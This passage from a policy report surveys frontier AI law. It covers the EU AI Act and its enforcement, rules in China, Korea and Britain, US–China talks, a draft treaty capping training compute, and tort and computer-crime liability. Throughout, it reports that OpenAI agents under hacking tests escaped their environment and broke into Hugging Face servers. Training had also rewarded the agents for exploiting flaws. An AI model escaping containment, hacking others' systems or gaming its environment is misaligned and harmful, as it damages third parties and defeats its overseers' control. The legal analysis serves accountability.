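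The Act's general-purpose category includes many models far from the frontier, and the basic duties are modest. Article 53 of the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lists four. A developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model presents a systemic risk.

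Systemic risk is the category that matters for frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines it as risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the Union market and spread widely through the products built on them. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can change the threshold without new legislation.

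Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission after a model qualifies or they learn that it will. The example model would cross 10^25 FLOP on the tenth day of training, but the developer would know this in advance from its own plans, so the two weeks would start before training did. The Commission should therefore learn of most frontier models months before their release, while California may learn of a new model only from the developer's public report.

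*Article 52*, also from the European Commission, makes the classification difficult to contest, because the developer has to show in its notification that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model if the developer doesn't notify it.

### What developers of the largest models must do

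Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming)
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

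Article 55 requires a developer to reduce the risk from its models, and the Commission can decide that it has not done enough. California's SB 53, by contrast, mainly requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, however weak. But Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk may remain or what level of security is "adequate".

The European definition of a serious incident is also broader than the American ones. It includes any death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It sets no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. California decided that the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable, but under the European definition an official could ask whether it caused serious harm to property or broke data protection law. According to Reuters'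 *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), OpenAI briefed the Commission before making the attack public, as Anthropic did with its own incidents.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns these broad duties into specific steps. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with developers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

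Before releasing such a model, a signatory to the safety chapter has to do the following:

1. Write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
3. Test the model for these risks. Independent outside evaluators must take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.
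4. Apply safeguards, protect the weights, and compare the remaining risk with limits set in advance. The developer may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.
5. Send the AI Office a model report that explains this decision. The full report can arrive up to 15 working days late if the developer sends an interim version first.

The developer sets the limits and does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, so this is not a licence. But the Office receives the developer's reasoning at about the time of release and can challenge it. The chapter also replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for incident reports, which range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, to five for serious cybersecurity breaches, to fifteen for harm to property.

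Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Anthropic has signed too. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed any part of the Code as of January 2026. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

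The Commission replies that the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show that it fulfils them by "alternative adequate means", and the Commission judges whether those means are good enough. Kaplan's objection has some merit regarding outside evaluators, because Article 55 requires testing but doesn't require outsiders to do it. Meta could therefore argue that rigorous internal tests satisfy the law. Its case against the risk assessments is weaker, because the Act itself requires them.

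Signing the Code has limited legal benefits. The European Commission must take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, and it says that signatories benefit from increased trust. But only official European standards can give a developer a formal presumption that it complies with the law, and the Code does not.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could discuss these duties with developers but not enforce them. Its formal powers began on 2 August 2026.

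| Power | What the Commission can demand | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Documents and other information needed to check compliance | The request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model, so that the Commission or independent experts can test it | The information received is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
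| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Compliance, risk mitigation, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It does not expressly attach that condition to a recall, although a recall is more drastic. A developer facing a recall would probably argue that the Commission should have tested the model first. The Commission can also avoid a confrontation by accepting a developer's promises and making them binding.

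Article 93 speaks of "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be liable for a fine. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so a start-up with €100 million in turnover could in principle be fined 15 per cent of it. California's maximum is much lower, at $1 million per violation. Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. People harmed by a model would have to seek compensation under other laws, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

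### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office began with information requests. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that the Office titled them "Simple request for information", though he did not find them simple. They were binding, since a developer that fails to comply with a request under Article 91 can be fined.

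The European Commission sent companies two sets of requests under the EU AI Act on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

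The Commission sharpened its tone after further reports about OpenAI's agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned that power in connection with specific incidents.

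In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the summer's break-ins, including whether they affected organisations in the EU. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine under these rules.

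### What the Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act while the Commission was preparing to enforce it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to simplify the rules, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its best-known change delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, and it kept the 10^25 FLOP presumption, the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and the maximum fine.

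The main change for frontier developers is who supervises their products. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The exceptions include systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts. The AI Office would supervise both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model behind it, but a national authority would normally supervise a tutoring app that another company built on the same model.

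The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. By the same date, generative systems already on sale before August had to mark their output as artificial, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. These rules affect the products frontier developers sell, but they don't address the risk that a model escapes during testing.

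Under an older transition period, developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. Because developers replace their best models within months, this mostly postpones duties for models no longer at the frontier.

### Models in testing and internal use

Some lawyers conclude that the Act did not apply to the summer's incidents, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents attacked other companies during tests. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as he believes happened with Hugging Face.

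That theory has little support in the text. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first making it available there, and making it available means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A model that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone. The Commission could instead rely on a sentence in Article 2 that keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act's scope. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an escape well.

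The Commission would have a stronger case under Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. If OpenAI later sold the model in the EU, or had already done so, the Commission could argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should have covered a break-out during testing. Bloomberg's sources also describe the possible case as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The developers could reply that Article 2 is a general exclusion, so Article 55 cannot cover activities that Article 2 excludes. No court has ruled on this.

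The gap is widest for a model that a developer trains in the United States, uses only there and never sells in Europe. Even the Commission's broad reading of internal use requires some link to the Union. A company could use a powerful model to automate its own research in California without creating that link. If it later sold a weaker model in Europe, the Act would apply to the weaker model.

Developers can also avoid the rules by keeping a released model out of the EU. This costs them revenue, so a delayed release is more plausible than a permanent exclusion. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address this problem for models with published weights. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the original developer's duties. However, that company may know little about how the model was trained, and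 it can't repeat the safety tests that should have taken place during development.

### Staff, objections and American pressure

The AI Office has to check the work of companies with far more money and technical staff than it has. In 2025 it had just over 125 employees, who also handled policy, research funding and the rest of the Act. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and its scientific panel has 60 experts. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. Until the facilities are ready, it will depend heavily on developers' own evaluations and on outside experts.

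Limited staff may partly explain why the AI Office prefers persuasion. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission document, describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for when the talks are not enough. Starting with talks is sensible for interpreting a new law, but less so for dealing with a dangerous model, since an official may need to act before the talks produce an agreement.

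Some companies that signed the Code still criticize it. Google warned when it signed that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. The Act requires the authorities to keep documents confidential, which addresses much of the concern about trade secrets, though a leak would still harm companies. xAI called the copyright rules an overreach. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, argues that the Act gives companies legal certainty, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the dispute over testing, in which developers could not have learned the Commission's position from the text alone. She has also defended the Act against doubts that it can keep up with the technology, and says its tools are sufficient for systems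 that escape human control.

The political risk comes mainly from Washington. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic would involve two of the most prominent. So far the pressure has not stopped the Commission from acting under other laws. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million for violating the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms. A first AI Act case would be riskier, because the Commission would have to defend an untested reading of the law while facing American retaliation.

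## Laws in China, Korea and Britain, and agreements between states

China, South Korea and Britain each have at least one serious AI developer or testing body. Each takes a different approach from the EU's, and none of their systems binds another government. China regulates services offered to the public, South Korea has copied the idea of a compute threshold, and Britain relies on a testing institute with no legal powers over developers.

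### China: filings, labels and state money

China has no general AI statute. Its main AI regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they open a chatbot to the public.

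A 2024 technical document, since replaced by a national standard, describes the assessment. The company asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks the document lists concern content, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Since September 2025, separate rules have required providers to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

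The Interim Measures regulate training only by requiring developers to use lawfully obtained data, and the 2024 document contained an instruction to check a random sample of it. But Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without filing anything under these rules. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is only guidance.

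The state can also influence developers as an investor and a customer. In January 2025 it set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) AI investment fund, and funds belonging to several cities bought shares in Zhipu (now Z.ai). A state-backed investor also holds 1 per cent of a key ByteDance subsidiary, with a seat on its board. The government can decide whose chips and models its agencies use. It can use these powers to influence training, but officials use them mainly to promote Chinese technology, and outsiders can rarely see what conditions they attach.

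### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system if its training compute exceeds a level set by decree. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The decree sets the level at 10^26 FLOP, as California does, but covers only systems that also use the most advanced technology and pose serious risks to life, safety or basic rights.

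"Throughout the life" includes training, so the Act goes further than China's rules. But it applies to businesses that provide AI, not to those that build it only for their own use. It also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea.

The sanctions are very weak. The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A foreign developer has more reason to worry about an order to suspend its service than about the fine.

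### Britain's institute without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's technology department. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, some before release, so its work can begin earlier than a Chinese filing, but only if the developer agrees. The institute cannot demand a model, delay its release or fine the developer.

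In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a frontier AI bill. Existing data protection law applies to personal data used in training, and the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or attach conditions to investments in AI companies, but neither requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Britain's arrangement also depends on American developers finding the institute useful, since most of them train their models elsewhere.

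### A convention that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024 and is meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026.

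The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members. No EU country appears separately on the list of signatories, so those three will probably have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine. Until then, signatories have only a general duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out.

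Once in force, the convention would require governments to assess AI's risks to human rights, provide remedies for people harmed, and consider whether some uses need a ban. These duties apply fully to public authorities, but for private companies each government may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will use the AI Act for this purpose, so its ratification requires little new of frontier developers. Ukraine has chosen the second option.

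The convention exempts much of what matters for frontier AI. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence. Research and development is also exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A conference of the parties would discuss how governments implement the convention, but it could not inspect data centres or impose penalties.

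### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make rules. The panel summarises research on the risks and benefits of AI, but its mandate excludes military uses and bars it from telling governments what to do. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments and other groups, and its first two sessions are scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

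The panel could still be useful to negotiators, who would need to agree on what models can do before they could agree on a limit. But the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. China wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

### The US–China dialogue

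The United States and China, which have the most capable developers, have instead begun to talk directly. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or specifies what the governments must tell each other.

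In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider agenda, saying he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the same interview, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", which is a much broader commitment. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general and says Xi called for AI to remain under human control.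 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

In November 2024, Xi and President Biden set a precedent by agreeing that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend this to conventional forces, where it is harder to say what counts as a human decision. A joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), covers nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

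The incident channel is the more practical of the two projects, but governments can only share incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both countries would first need to require their main developers to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might be one trigger. The United States has no such federal requirement, and California decided that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable under its law. China is somewhat better prepared because its cybersecurity rules already require companies to report serious network incidents within hours, although they were not written for escaped models.

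Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the United States and China can achieve. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any shared limit hard to accept. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What a binding limit would require

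Some company leaders have called for international coordination on the pace of development, but a binding agreement would need far more detail than they have given. One detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with four main elements:

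- **A measurable limit.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP are allowed under monitoring.
- **Declarations.** Governments locate and register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, and move the chips to monitored sites.
- **Inspection.** Inspectors check the sites and what the chips are doing, while intelligence agencies and whistleblowers help to find hidden ones.
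- **A response to breach.** Members can begin with measures such as trade restrictions and escalate to sabotage or military action.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would exceed it almost a hundredfold, so the agreement would stop frontier training as companies now do it. The figure of 16 chips follows from this limit, because 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to reach it, which gives inspectors time to find them.

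A larger hidden cluster is the obvious danger. The table shows how many H100-type chips, running at half their peak speed, a cheating government would need to reach different limits in 90 days. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| Training limit (FLOP) | Chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (the draft agreement) | About 260 | 0.4 megawatts |
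| 10^26 (California's threshold) | About 26,000 | 36 megawatts |
| 10^27 (a possible "pacing" limit) | About 260,000 | 360 megawatts |

A site with 260 chips could fit in an ordinary office building and would be almost invisible from outside, while one with 260,000 would need as much power as a small city and would probably show up in satellite images and electricity records. An agreement that only slowed the largest training runs would therefore be much easier to verify than one that stopped frontier development, but it would leave most of the danger that worries Scher and colleagues.

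The draft's best answer is to track chips from the factory. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new ones and compare sales records with what they find in data centres. This works less well for chips already sold, especially smuggled ones. Finding a few hundred missing chips among millions would be very difficult.

Inspectors also have to know what declared chips are doing, because a data centre can serve customers one week and train a model the next. Monitoring traffic between chips, or rerunning samples of recorded work, could help inspectors tell the two apart. Rival governments have not tried such methods on each other's largest data centres, and each would worry that the other's inspectors were stealing model weights or military secrets.

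As algorithms improve, a permitted training run of 10^24 FLOP could yield a more capable model each year. The draft therefore lets the coalition lower its limits and bans some research outright. The research ban is the draft's weakest part. It is far harder to check than a limit on chips, because a few scientists can develop a new training method on a small, legal cluster.

Arms control is only a partial precedent for an agreement on AI. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Missiles stay in service for decades, but a 90-day training run could begin and end between two inspections. An AI agreement would therefore need continuous monitoring, and its members would have to agree within weeks on how to respond to a violation.

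### How a president could commit the United States

Under the Constitution, the president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree. From January 2027, Democrats would need 11 Republican votes to reach two-thirds if every senator voted, the same number they would need to override a veto. The president can also ask both chambers to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as Congress has done for many trade deals. That takes a simple majority in each chamber and the usual 60 Senate votes to end debate.

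An executive agreement made on the president's authority alone needs no vote in Congress. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements, mainly for settling financial claims with other countries. A president could probably use one to share incident reports with China or receive Chinese experts at a government laboratory. But a federal arms control law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the president can commit the country to reduce or limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. A cap on training that also covered military AI might fall under that law.

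A sole executive agreement also gives the president little new power over American companies. The government would still need a statute to stop a developer from training a model in Texas, as it would under most treaties.

The choice affects how long a commitment lasts. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. The September dialogue with China is weaker still. It appears to be a political understanding, so either government could stop attending.

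Senate approval gives a treaty only limited protection against withdrawal by a later president. In 2019 President Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty without asking for the consent of the Senate, which had approved it in 1988. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president may do this alone. Congress can make withdrawal harder. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though a president might challenge that restriction.

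A domestic statute implementing the agreement is more durable because it stays in force until it expires or Congress repeals it. If Congress wrote the training limit directly into such a statute, a president who abandoned the agreement could stop inspections by foreign officials but could not lawfully cancel the limit on American developers.

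## Liability for harm caused by AI systems

American tort claims over AI mostly rely on negligence or product liability. Some scholars would add strict liability, which courts already apply to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

### How a claim works

In negligence, the claimant must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Judges sometimes explain carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A company is careless if:

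B < P × L

B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If spending $1 million would remove a 1 in 100 chance of a $500 million loss, the expected loss is $5 million, so a reasonable company would spend the money.

The probability of harm is hard to estimate for a model whose developer can't predict how it will pursue a task. Causation is also hard to prove when several parties are involved. Suppose a criminal uses an app built on a frontier model to write malicious software, then attacks a hospital with outdated systems. The developer could blame the criminal, the app's maker and the hospital. A court could still hold the developer liable if the misuse was foreseeable, but the hospital would need records from other companies to show that the model made a difference. If the criminal ran the model from published weights on a private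 computer, those records may not exist.

Product liability focuses on whether a product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. Every copy of a model is the same, so most AI claims concern design or warnings. Many states require proof that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult for an outsider to provide because retraining a model to prevent one dangerous answer can change many others. Software may also not count as a product. McCarty (2026), in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*, notes that software sold as a service has typically been less exposed to liability than products.

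Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a company pays for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts reserve this rule for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, that training and deploying some advanced models should qualify. Claimants would no longer have to argue about the burden of precautions (B) and the probability of harm (P), but they would still have to prove causation.

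### The Hugging Face breach as a negligence case

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of these rules because OpenAI has published much of the evidence a claimant would need. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with the usual safeguards off, and it prompted them to pursue advanced attacks. The models got out of the test environment through a flaw in the only software connecting it to the outside.

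OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call let the evaluation continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their environment.

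These facts make a strong case that OpenAI was careless. The warnings indicated a higher probability of harm, and pausing a test is easy. OpenAI could reply that it had isolated the test and that nobody knew about the flaw, but this is less convincing for the weeks after the first warning. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), but common practice is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held a tugboat company liable for having no working radios, although few tugs carried them.

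Causation is also easier to prove than usual, because no outside user was involved and Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that two flaws in Hugging Face's software helped the agents. In California, those flaws could reduce the damages but would not defeat the claim.

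The weakest element of a negligence claim is damage. The agents opened only five customer datasets, and Hugging Face's main loss was probably the cost of investigating and rebuilding its systems. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss.

The alternatives to negligence fit this case badly. OpenAI says the main cause of the intrusion was an internal research model it never intended to sell, so a court might not treat the model as a product under product liability law. The evidence of carelessness weakens the case for strict liability, because if better isolation would have prevented the attack, reasonable care could have made the test safe.

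### Who could sue

| Possible claimant | Likely claim against OpenAI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Negligence | Its loss is mostly financial |
| Dataset owners and users of other affected services | Negligence | Little provable loss |
| Advocacy groups | Unfair competition | They must have lost money or property |
| State attorneys general | Consumer protection and public nuisance | They must prove deception, unlawful conduct or a danger to the public |

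Dataset owners might also sue Hugging Face over its own security flaws, subject to its terms of service.

Hugging Face has indicated that it will not sue OpenAI. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued in late September because its founder wanted "somebody" to sue. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's technology out of other people's computers. It says it has not been hacked itself, as far as it knows. This is a problem because, since 2004, California has required private claimants in unfair competition cases to show a loss. The group could argue that it spent staff time responding to the danger, since the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

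### Whether the breach was a computer crime

A person who knowingly did what the agents did would be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), as Alston & Bird (2026) point out. But the Act's main hacking offences require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorization, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests using a provision that covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". Testing a model skilled at hacking without safeguards, on a system with an outside connection, could well be reckless. But the recklessness standard applies only to the damage, so a prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional.

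Two precedents cited for the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face are of limited use because the defendants deliberately sent software to other people's machines. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled far more computers than he expected. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asks how OpenAI's case is different, since Morris's program was also an experiment that escaped. But Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, and the appeals court held that he didn't also need to intend the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent the software update that caused the problem. OpenAI, by contrast, told its models to attack targets in a test.

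A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was wilfully blind, meaning that after the warnings it strongly suspected its agents were entering other systems and avoided finding out, but the published facts look more like poor judgement. A civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act faces the same difficulty, and the Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases of AI hacking, but it cannot change what prosecutors must prove. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may also fail to cover the reckless release of a dangerous system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*.

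### Investigations and California's lawsuit

Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. No prosecution had become public by early December. In August, attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve its records and halt its internal hacking tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Alabama then issued a subpoena under its consumer protection law. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the FTC is investigating the whole industry.

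On 16 November, California became the first state to sue over the attacks. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks.

The unfair competition claim avoids the main weaknesses of a private case, because the state doesn't need to show its own loss. To prove deception, the state can compare OpenAI's public assurances of strict control and constant oversight with the warnings in the company's own report. It doesn't need to show that anyone intended a hack.

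The public nuisance claim is less certain, because courts developed the doctrine for problems such as blocked roads and polluted water. But California courts have interpreted it broadly. In 2017, an appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes. To show that the danger continues, the state cites an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security, in which the training run continued for about two hours after the company detected the problem.

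The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be trivial for OpenAI:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

California could instead try to count each misleading statement as a separate violation. It did so against Johnson & Johnson over the marketing of pelvic mesh, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than any penalties.

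### Chatbots and software as a product

Chatbot cases fit product liability better because the victims usually used a released product. The most important ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the mother's claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component, which suggests that a frontier developer could be liable for an app that another company builds on its model.

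The ruling has limited weight because the judge had to assume the mother's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury or appeals court could consider the case. The distinction between design and ideas is also hard to apply to a language model, because a harmful answer results from the developer's training choices.

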